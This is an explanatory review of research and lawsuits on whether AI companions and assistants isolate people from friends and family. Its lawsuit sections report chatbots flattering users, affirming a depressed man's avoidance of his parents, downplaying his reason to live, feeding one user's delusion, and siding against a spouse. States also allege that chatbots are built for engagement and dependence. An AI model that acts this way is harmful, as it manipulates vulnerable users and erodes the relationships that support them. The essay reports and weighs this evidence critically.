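Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated conversations containing nearly 465,000 messages. Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 12% of respondents, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated conversations, 93% had at least one that the researchers classed as companionship.

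People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being (β = 0.27), a score that combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. But people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used it equally intensively (β = −0.48). The pattern was the same when companionship use was identified from people's descriptions of the chatbot (β = −0.32) or from their conversations (β = −0.27).

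Confiding in friends usually goes with better well-being, but among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, being more willing to confide in the chatbot went with worse well-being. At an average level of openness with the chatbot, these users' well-being was 0.28 lower than other users'. The estimates imply a gap of 0.66 for people one standard deviation more open than average, and no gap for people one standard deviation less open. This pattern was clear only for people who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship use from people's descriptions, the difference could have been due to chance.

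Confiding in a chatbot may not be what hurts people, because those who are suffering have more to confide. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run in either direction.

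Users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and more willing to tell it personal things. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whether people had many close ties or few. The difference was not significant (β = 0.07), and a further test suggested it was too small to matter. Companions did not seem to make up for a lack of friends or to do more harm to people who had few friends.

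Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the figures in the paper show the opposite. Intense use went with higher well-being overall, and the link was stronger for people with few ties (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size) than for people with many (about 0.14 at one standard deviation above). Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. Neither interpretation shows that chatbot use changed anyone's well-being.

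### The same kind of users a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, several of the same researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship at the end (β = 0.32), even after the researchers controlled for earlier companionship use.

How people used Character.AI at the start had almost no direct association with their well-being a year later (β between −0.03 and −0.04, not significant). The link in the paper's subtitle depends on how they were using it at the end of the year. People who used the app more at that point spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17 for intensity of use), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (β of about 0.15). Multiplying these two coefficients puts the whole path at about −0.03, or −0.02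 by the researchers' more exact estimate. An effect of that size would be very hard to notice in any one person's life.

The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. A student who moved to a new city in the spring might be seeing fewer people, feeling worse and using Character.AI more by the autumn, all because of the move. The result is consistent with chatbots replacing time with people, but also with lonely people turning to chatbots. The extra dinners eaten alone in the randomised French trial are better evidence that chatbots replace time with people.

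Most of the original participants did not return, often because they had left the survey platform. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

### Could companions widen social inequality?

In September 2026, three researchers in Singapore argued that the debate over AI companions should focus on who benefits and who is harmed, rather than on whether companions are good or bad. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen (who also worked on the Aalto study) and Liu Nan, proposes a framework based on existing studies and does not report a new experiment. SmarterArticles summarises the paper in *The Loneliness Divide* (2026).

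They expect a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which companions help people who already have good relationships and leave isolated people further behind. A woman with a close family and several good friends might use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation with her brother, and then have the conversation. A man with nobody to call might use the same app in place of friends. Over time he would get less practice at reading faces, waiting his turn and putting up with disagreement, and so would find it harder to make friends if he tried. The Singapore researchers call this loss of skill "social deskilling".

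Research on the early internet offers a precedent. In 1998 a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team returned to the same households, most of the harm had disappeared. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. SmarterArticles points out that a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people, which is a reason to expect a larger gap between these groups with AI companions. Early findings of harm from companions still call for some caution, since the average harm first reported for the internet did not last.

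There is good evidence that people with fewer ties are more likely to use chatbots for company. Folk and Dunn found this over time, and Zhang and colleagues found it among Character.AI users. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika were lonely, but 30 of the students said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Some of the people who rely most on a companion may also benefit most from it.

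The evidence that companions harm isolated people more is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues found no such difference between isolated and well-connected Character.AI users. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophantic AI affected people with weaker ties more, and more vulnerable people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial did not report a greater effect on their relationships. In Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey of 404 regular companion users, the size of people's social networks helped explain their loneliness, but how much they used companions did not directly predict it. These studies give no support to the idea that the same use does more damage to someone with fewer friends, though none was designed mainly to detect such a difference and some were too small to do so reliably.

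Companions could widen inequality in well-being even if they affected all users equally, because isolated people use them more. In the Character.AI data, people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller than average were about 3 percentage points more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. If such use lowers well-being by the full 0.48, the extra use would lower this group's average well-being by roughly 0.014 (0.03 × 0.48). The smaller network was itself associated with well-being about 0.5 lower, roughly 35 times as much.

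On these numbers, companions add very little to an existing inequality, but the estimate covers only people who already use Character.AI. If isolated people are also much more likely to take up a companion, the effect on society would be larger, and it could grow as more people use companions.

The studies also don't show that people who seek company from companions find it harder to stop using them. About a quarter of the people who returned for the second Character.AI survey had stopped using chatbots, and those who had started out mainly for companionship were no less likely to have stopped than anyone else. Non-binary people were more likely than men or women to use the app mainly for companionship, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of support offline. But a year later, their odds of still using it were about a third of women's. This estimate is imprecise because it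 comes from fewer than 40 non-binary people, but it is not what we would expect if people with less support found it hardest to leave.

People's circumstances also predict their use less reliably than the theory implies. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. In the Aalto interviews, the man who rehearsed a conversation with his friend was a widower, and the woman who felt that Replika was enough was married or living with a partner. Two interviews can't refute a theory about whole populations, but they show that having a partner is a poor guide to whether an AI companion will replace friends.

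Deskilling is the least tested part of the argument. These studies relied on people's own reports of how they felt, how much time they spent with others and how they used chatbots, and did not test whether they had become worse at conversation. Researchers could test this by recording companion users talking to a stranger, recording them again a year later, and having people who know nothing about the study rate both conversations.

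### Teenagers, older adults and autistic people

The long studies provide little evidence about teenagers, one of the groups people worry about most. According to a survey cited in *Living with AI Companions*, about three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion. But Folk and Dunn surveyed adults, both Character.AI studies excluded anyone under 18, and the Aalto researchers did not know the ages of the Reddit users. Liu Nan argues that young people may be less able to recognise a companion's limits or the commercial interests behind it. Teenagers are also still learning how to argue with a friend and make up afterwards, so deskilling, if it happens, could matter more for them than for adults. These are good reasons to study teenagers directly, but they don't show that teenagers fare worse, and results from adults in their twenties can't show whether they do.

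Few older adults take part in these studies. Only 7% of the people in the first Character.AI survey were over 50, and the oldest person who returned for the second was 66. Someone who signs up for Character.AI at 60 is also probably unlike a housebound woman of 85 whose daughter has bought her a talking robot. The robot might replace little human contact at first, but it could make it easier for her relatives to feel that she has enough company. A study that counted family visits before and after the robot arrived would be more useful here than another loneliness questionnaire.

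Rehearsing with a chatbot looks most promising for autistic adults, but the Stanford study that Axios described used a specialised chatbot designed for practice, and commercial companions aren't. A companion may be more patient and predictable than most people, which could make it comfortable to practise with or give users a reason not to move on to people. None of the long studies reports results for autistic users separately, so nobody knows how often either happens.

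## Does using an AI assistant for everyday tasks reduce human contact?

Most people use AI assistants for practical tasks, such as fixing a tap or finishing a report, rather than for company. If this use reduces each person's contact with others even slightly, the total loss could exceed the loss from companion apps, because far more people use AI this way.

Using an assistant for everyday tasks could increase human contact by saving people time. Someone who drafts a report with an assistant in ten minutes instead of two hours may leave work in time for dinner with friends. But assistants could also reduce contact by removing reasons to talk. A worker may ask an assistant a question they would have put to a colleague, and two friends who would have spent an evening planning a trip together may let an assistant plan it in a minute.

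### Why small encounters matter

Brief everyday exchanges, such as five minutes with a neighbour about a tap, may improve people's wellbeing. In an experiment reported in *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014), people who smiled at a barista, made eye contact and chatted briefly were in a better mood afterwards than people who bought their coffee as efficiently as possible, apparently in part because they felt a greater sense of belonging. A study led by Hanne Collins, with data from eight countries, linked happiness to the whole mix of people someone talks to, including acquaintances and strangers as well as family (Michigan Public, 2023). In the UBC trial, even texting a randomly chosen fellow student made people less lonely.

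The closest earlier work to the research on AI is on smartphones. In *Digitally connected, socially disconnected* (2017), Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn sent 274 students to find an unfamiliar building 10 to 12 minutes' walk away. Some could use their phones, and the others had to leave them behind. Over 80% of the students with phones spoke to nobody on the way, compared with under 10% of those without. Afterwards, the phone users felt less connected to other people (d = −0.43).

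The students with phones were also in a slightly better mood (d = 0.25), apparently because the phone made the building easier to find. In the second experiment, 12% of the students without phones never found it. A tool can therefore reduce human contact while leaving its user satisfied, and someone who judges it by how well the task went may not notice the loss.

People may also overestimate the risk of being rebuffed when they ask someone. Kushlev and colleagues cite a study in which Chicago commuters expected fewer than half of their fellow passengers to be willing to talk to them. None of those who tried reported being snubbed.

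### Two weeks without AI

Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student who worked on both Character.AI studies, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many earlier experiments had asked people to start using AI. She wanted to study people who already used it regularly, so she and her colleagues had them stop.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. They gave the comparison group a short break, rather than none, to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to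 discourage dropping out.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices, though it couldn't detect the use of other assistants on their phones. Among participants who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

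| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Number of people seen, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
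| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | No |
| Mood and general well-being | No clear effect | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

After losing access to AI, participants saw more people and worked about as long as the comparison group. This suggests that AI hadn't mainly been giving them more time for each other. Many employees have fixed hours, however, so without AI they may have got less done rather than stayed late. The experiment doesn't rule out that AI saves time, but any contact this time allowed didn't make up for whatever contact they lost by using AI.

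The loneliness result also fits with the French trial, in which daily AI conversations made people lonelier. But those conversations were personal, while most of the Americans had been using ChatGPT for practical matters.

Two weeks after the break ended, when everyone could use AI again, people in the 14-day group were still less lonely. They also felt more competent and more in control of their choices, though neither difference had been clear at the end of the break. Mood and general well-being still showed no difference.

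### How much is a tenth of a standard deviation?

For one person, β = −0.10 is a tiny effect. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points, it equals one point, or roughly one answer changing from "sometimes" to "rarely". If the groups had started out equally lonely, about 54% of the 14-day group would have ended up less lonely than the average person in the one-day group, compared with 50% if the break had no effect.

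The same shift could matter across a large population. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant regularly, and we call the loneliest 10 million severely lonely. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.10 standard deviations, the number of severely lonely people drops by about 1.6 million, to 8.4 million.

This calculation assumes that people who will give up AI for $40 a week are like everyone else. It also assumes that if a whole population took a break, it would work the same way as when one person takes a break and their friends still have ChatGPT. If everyone stopped at once, people would receive more requests for help as well as make more, so the effect on contact could be larger.

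A rough calculation from the published figures gives the estimate a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the reported size. Dolan notes that the researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.30. They had planned to compare only the surveys from before and at the end of the break, but their main analysis also included all the surveys in between. Zhao and colleagues report that a version of the planned analysis produced estimates of similar size in the same direction.

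### Could something else explain the result?

Participants knew how long their break from AI was, and they reported on their own loneliness and social lives. Those who gave up AI for two weeks, and were asked most days how many people they had seen, might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They might then have remembered more conversations or deliberately had more. They also earned $80 for completing the break, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, which could have made them view it more favourably.

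But a person who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported a better mood too, and the 14-day group didn't. Kushlev and colleagues also checked for this problem by describing their building search to 102 other people, who did not expect phones to affect how connected the students felt. People may have stronger expectations about AI in 2026 than they had about phones a decade earlier.

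In the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (β = −0.43), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. This mismatch doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the records vary a lot and cover only one assistant. It is still a reason to be cautious about the self-reported social contact, which the researchers could not check against any record.

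People also dropped out at different rates. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the last survey of the two weeks and 76% completed the follow-up, compared with 74% and 66% in the one-day group. If some people left the one-day group because they had become busy with friends, those who stayed would make the longer break look more effective than it was. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but only using characteristics they had measured.

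Reduced screen time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. In 9% of answers, people credited spending less time on their devices, which gave them more free time or fewer distractions. Roughly 20 people (8%) mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. People may not notice every time they ask a person instead of AI, but by their own accounts, turning to others mattered no more than spending less time on screens.

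Earlier experiments found that giving up social media can also increase offline socialising. A better comparison group would therefore give up another app that takes up as much of the day as ChatGPT. If those people also became less lonely, the effect would not be specific to giving up AI.

The screen-time explanation implies that people who had spent more hours a day on AI should have benefited more, because they got more time back, but they did not. This is also a problem for the displacement explanation, since someone who asks ChatGPT forty questions a day should have more conversations with people to regain than someone who asks five.

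The benefit was greater for people with older ChatGPT accounts. The researchers suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. That is possible, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in their jobs, ages or personalities.

They also used mediation analysis to test whether changes in people's social lives explained the fall in loneliness. In separate calculations, time spent socialising one week into the break accounted for a 0.025 standard deviation reduction in loneliness at the end, and satisfaction with social interactions accounted for a reduction of 0.054. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it has the same weakness as Ibrahim and colleagues' mediation analysis, since they didn't randomly assign people to socialise more.

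The experiment is good evidence that a two-week break from AI changes what regular users report about their social lives, but weaker evidence that they had been asking AI questions they would otherwise have asked other people.

### Do people ask their colleagues less?

A much smaller study shows why someone might avoid asking a person for help. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, keep diaries while going without the models for four working days. The participants felt that asking for help burdened others. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Another normally switched from ChatGPT to Grok for a second perspective instead of consulting a person.

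Without AI, participants turned to other people more, and two of them found people more helpful than a language model. But some put tasks off until the study was over or accepted lower standards, so taking AI away does not necessarily restore the conversations it replaced.

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They asked 248 American office workers who regularly used AI at work to imagine preparing a presentation with or without AI. The workers then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

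On a 5-point scale, these ratings were 0.24 points lower when AI had helped with the task. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and smaller for checking work (0.26). The drops for looking up facts (0.12) and seeking reassurance (0.17) could have been due to chance. Ratings for looking up facts may have changed little because people were already least inclined to ask a colleague for that kind of help. Whether AI assisted or did the whole task made no clear difference.

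The participants reported only their intentions, and someone who says they wouldn't need a colleague's ideas might still talk to that colleague out of habit. The same people also rated scenarios with and without AI, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing.

Evidence about what people do at work is less worrying. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with more than 6,000 workers at several companies, in which a random half received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Software logs showed no significant change in time spent in meetings. Workers who used Copilot spent three fewer hours a week on email, and the researchers conclude that AI mostly changed what people could change alone rather than what they had to coordinate with others. In a survey of software developers, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025)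 found that more than 90% reported no change in how often they had meetings, whether or not they used AI frequently.

Meeting time is a poor measure of this kind of displacement, though, because meetings are usually scheduled regardless of what any one person does. The logs also could not record a quick question in a corridor. Less time on email does not necessarily mean less contact either, since Copilot may help people get through the same messages faster.

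Fewer questions can also be a relief to the colleague who used to answer them. The loss of contact may depend on how a workplace sets up its AI. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, people were 0.31 points more willing to seek a colleague's help when their exchange with the AI took place in a shared workspace than when it was private. Some explained that the colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves.

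## What do the lawsuits and case reports show?

Lawsuits describe a few people whose relationships fell apart, while experiments and surveys report small average changes across hundreds or thousands of people. Some lawsuits quote what the chatbot wrote about a mother, a brother or a spouse. But each complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only one side's account.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

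Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become withdrawn after he started using the app.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that defence at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. This early in a case, a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a lawsuit if true.

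In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants agreed to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, the Californian broadcaster KION reports. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), which also notes that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. A trial might have examined whether the chatbot drew him away from his family or whether he turned to it because he was already unwell.

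### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him and displaced his relationships with family and friends. In one exchange they quote, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother might love him but had met only the version Adam let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything. The reply makes the brother seem less close than ChatGPT without criticising him. Ibrahim and colleagues linked this kind of comparison to lower satisfaction with social life.

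OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November 2025 filing. OpenAI wrote that Raine had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI wrote that these replies pointed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals".

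*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also said the chats quoted by the family "require more context". The company gave the court more records under seal, so the public can't compare them with the family's quotations. It also argues that Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for material other people post, blocks the family's claims.

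Both sides could be quoting the record accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one conversation and make a brother seem distant in another. To judge whether ChatGPT isolated Raine, we would need to know how many of the 100 or more replies suggested a particular relative or friend rather than a hotline, and what ChatGPT wrote when he resisted. The case appears unresolved as of December 2026.

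### Shamblin v. OpenAI

Isolation is central to the lawsuit over Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23, two months after finishing a master's degree in Texas. Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for his parents, quotes his ChatGPT conversations at length. The conversations began in October 2023 with questions about coursework. When he mentioned in January 2024 that his father supported his seeing a therapist, ChatGPT replied that this was "cool" and encouraged him to go. By the end of 2024, its replies had become chatty and full of slang, and it was saving details about him for later conversations.

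The table shows how it replied in the summer of 2025, when he was avoiding his family.

| Date in 2025 | What Shamblin told ChatGPT | How ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|---|
| From 31 May | He had panicked when his mother rang about a job | His body remembered "the judgment, the eggshells" |
| About 4 June | He was not answering his parents' calls | Silencing his phone felt like "keeping control" |
| 9 June | He felt guilty for ignoring his mother's birthday | "you don't owe anyone your presence" |
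| 17 June | The police had checked on him at his parents' request | The visit was "violating" |
| 21 June | He had let his father's call ring | "power move" |
| 4 July | He had not answered his siblings' texts | It offered to help him write a short message, but called his isolation "a lifeboat" |

In most of these replies, ChatGPT gave him permission not to answer. It never expressed jealousy in them or told him outright to cut off his family. His guilt about the birthday might have led him to ring his mother, but ChatGPT advised him not to get in touch while guilt was pushing him into a "performance".

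He had described a moment of panic in which he wondered whether he had done anything wrong. ChatGPT's first reply also attributed this to past judgement by his parents. The complaint cites affectionate messages he sent them in August 2024 and on Mother's Day 2025, and alleges that nothing in his ChatGPT history suggested problems with them, which would mean that ChatGPT invented the grievance.

However, the lawyers' descriptions sometimes go further than the messages they quote. They write that ChatGPT told him to keep playing Fortnite instead of contacting people who cared about him. In the quoted reply, ChatGPT wrote that he didn't have to text his parents that night and that he was still fighting, even if it looked like playing a game. The lawyers also write that ChatGPT castigated his parents over the police visit, but in another reply about the visit, it acknowledged that his mother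 hadn't been sleeping and that his father had asked whether he knew they loved him.

His parents also allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide in a final conversation lasting more than four hours. When he mentioned that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, ChatGPT played down the loss. His relationship with his brother was giving him a reason to stay alive, and ChatGPT's reply weakened that reason.

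OpenAI's arguments in the Raine case, about missing context and earlier risk factors, could apply here too. In February 2026, this case joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which lets one judge manage similar lawsuits together, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. That October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, expected three new suits to join the proceeding.

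### Friendships and marriages

Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina, survived what her lawyers call a mental health crisis induced by ChatGPT. She first used it for work and later asked it about spirituality. According to *ChatGPT and Teen Tragedy*, ChatGPT convinced her that her friends and family were "spirit-constructed energies" she could disregard. Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that ChatGPT also pushed her to quit her job and run up debts, and advised her to reject help from the police when they came to her home. She was later involuntarily committed to psychiatric care. Her case is part of the same San Francisco proceeding.

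A delusion can isolate someone even if the chatbot never criticises their friends. Amanda Montell, a linguist who studies the language of cults, says in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special* that a user and ChatGPT can build a shared delusion that no one else can understand. Friends who try to talk the user out of it may then seem ignorant or hostile.

Marriages can suffer from chatbot use even when neither spouse is delusional or in crisis. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key role in ending their marriages or long-term relationships. One husband said his wife had started analysing their marriage with ChatGPT without his knowledge. Arguments they had settled years earlier came back, and the marriage fell apart in about four weeks. Another interviewee said her husband quoted ChatGPT when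 a couples' counsellor challenged him, and then refused to go back.

Harrison Dupré also obtained a recording of a married couple, both women, in a car with their young children. The driver described their problems to ChatGPT aloud and asked how "a million therapists" would see them. ChatGPT replied that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. It also accused the wife of "avoidance through boundaries" because she had asked not to argue in front of the children. The recording is stronger evidence than an ex-partner's memory because it captures ChatGPT judging the wife from her spouse's account.

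These stories still come mostly from one side of bitter disputes. Nearly all the people interviewed were going through a divorce, often with a custody fight, and had reason to blame something other than themselves. Several said their spouses had accused them of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT, and they deny the abuse. If any of those accusations were true, ChatGPT may have helped someone leave a dangerous relationship. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the marriages may have been bad and that the advice may have been sound.

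OpenAI told her it was working with experts to make ChatGPT respond with care in sensitive moments. It had already written in August 2025 that ChatGPT shouldn't answer questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think them through. The driver's leading questions show why this is hard. She wasn't asking whether to leave, so a rule about breakups might not have changed ChatGPT's reply.

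A chatbot can also damage the relationships of people who never use it. In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that described her as abusive and dangerous. He then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Another suit, described by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), alleges that ChatGPT told a delusional man that his mother was a threat before he killed her, although she had never used the chatbot herself.

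### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight new suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Most of their examples concern suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice.

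The main claim about relationships in these suits is that ChatGPT imitates one. The states cite its sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect.

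The states' main claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so they could win without showing that ChatGPT isolates people. But the suits could bring out internal documents about how the company designed and tested ChatGPT's friendliness, which would be useful evidence whoever wins.

### What transcripts can and can't show

If the quotations in the Shamblin transcripts are accurate, a general-purpose assistant praised a depressed young man for not answering his father's call. Surveys can record whether people say they see less of their families, but not what a chatbot wrote to them at such a moment. Researchers had already produced isolating replies by having AI models play the users, but the transcripts show a real person receiving them repeatedly over several weeks.

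In at least three of the lawsuits that TechCrunch examined, ChatGPT explicitly encouraged users to cut off loved ones, but the lawsuits can't show how common such replies are. Lawyers brought those cases because something terrible had happened, and people don't sue when ChatGPT encourages them to call a relative and the call goes well. Even if only one in ten million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages led to a reply like those Shamblin received, there would be about 250 such replies every day. The lawsuits are consistent with that rate, a much higher one, or a lower one.

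Each side also chooses which parts of a conversation to present, so neither shows what a typical reply was like. Shamblin's parents quote a small part of nearly two years of messages, and their lawyers had good reason to choose the most damaging. In the Raine case, OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals but doesn't say how many times Raine needed one.

### Isolation that came first

By the end of 2024, Shamblin was anxious and depressed. When he came home that December, he no longer wanted to go to the gym with his father, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants. He began to withdraw from other people in early 2025. In the complaint, the replies that discourage contact with his family start at the end of May, so they can't have caused the earlier withdrawal.

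His parents' lawyers also blame the earlier decline on AI, because he was already spending a lot of time with ChatGPT and similar products. That is possible, but depression could have led him both to avoid people and to talk to chatbots, much as loneliness seemed to do in Folk and Dunn's survey. He had another reason to avoid his parents' calls, as he had not applied for jobs and didn't want them to find out.

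ChatGPT could still have prolonged a withdrawal that it didn't start. Someone who has just started ignoring his mother's calls may be unusually easy to influence in either direction, and a good friend would probably have told him to call her. California courts generally ask whether something was a substantial factor in causing harm, which allows for other causes, so a jury could accept that Shamblin was already depressed and still hold OpenAI responsible.

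The marriages raise the same problem. The husband who blamed ChatGPT for the collapse of his marriage within four weeks also said that he and his wife had almost separated in 2023. She may have gone to ChatGPT because she was unhappy again, in which case the conversations were partly a symptom. But the couple had recovered from one crisis and might have recovered from this one if ChatGPT had not kept affirming one side.

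### What a full record could settle

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. In Shamblin's case, a full set of ChatGPT logs would show whether he had ever complained about his parents before the reply about "eggshells". Readers who didn't know what happened to him could mark every message in which he mentioned a relative, then count how many replies encouraged contact, discouraged it or did neither. Those counts would settle much of the argument about whether the chats were quoted selectively.

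Comparing the logs with his phone records would show whether he usually ignored a call first and told ChatGPT afterwards, or asked it what to do while the phone was ringing. In the first case, its approval may have mattered less. The ChatGPT logs might still be incomplete. According to the complaint from Lanier Law Firm, he wrote in July that AI apps took up about 16 hours of his day. Lawyers would need the other apps' records to know how much of that time he spent with ChatGPT.

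OpenAI's own documents could show whether the company tested how ChatGPT responds to users who avoid their families, and whether it kept features it knew made people dependent. Engineers could also run the same messages through earlier versions of the model. If an older version's replies encouraged him to call his mother, that would be strong evidence that a change in the product had altered the advice.

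None of this would show whether he would have made the call. Researchers would need data from many users to study that question. OpenAI could take a random sample of people who told ChatGPT that they were avoiding a relative, remove their names, and see how it replied and how often they later mentioned getting back in touch. The company could also compare conversations from just before and after an update that made ChatGPT more agreeable, since users don't choose when an update arrives. If fewer people reported a reconciliation after the update, that would be much better evidence of cause than any single transcript, although the logs would miss phone calls that users never mentioned.

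## Is it harmful to prefer an AI to other people?

Many of the people in the lawsuits were in crisis, and some had lost touch with reality. Imagine instead a 50-year-old translator who spends most evenings talking to an AI companion. She is content, and she knows that the companion is software its company could change at any time. She used to have dinner with friends on Fridays, but stopped because she prefers talking to the companion.

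The translator's answers to a questionnaire about her mood would show nothing wrong. On Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, whether she has been harmed depends on whether she is worse off, and on what that means. If a good life consists of feeling good or getting what you want, she has lost nothing. But many philosophers think that some things, including friendship, make a life better even for someone who wouldn't miss them. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could supply any experience a person wanted. He argued that people would have good reason not to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. The translator is a harder case for critics because she isn't deceived, whereas people in Nozick's machine would believe that their experiences were real.

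### Does a friend have to be able to care?

One objection to AI friendship is that a friend cares about you for your own sake and could have chosen not to, while an AI companion can neither care about you that way nor make that choice. If so, the translator has given up something valuable for something merely pleasant.

The idea that friends must care about each other goes back at least to Aristotle. He defined friendship as mutual goodwill for the other's own sake, as *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) explains. An essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, lists more requirements, including shared values, honesty about oneself and equality.

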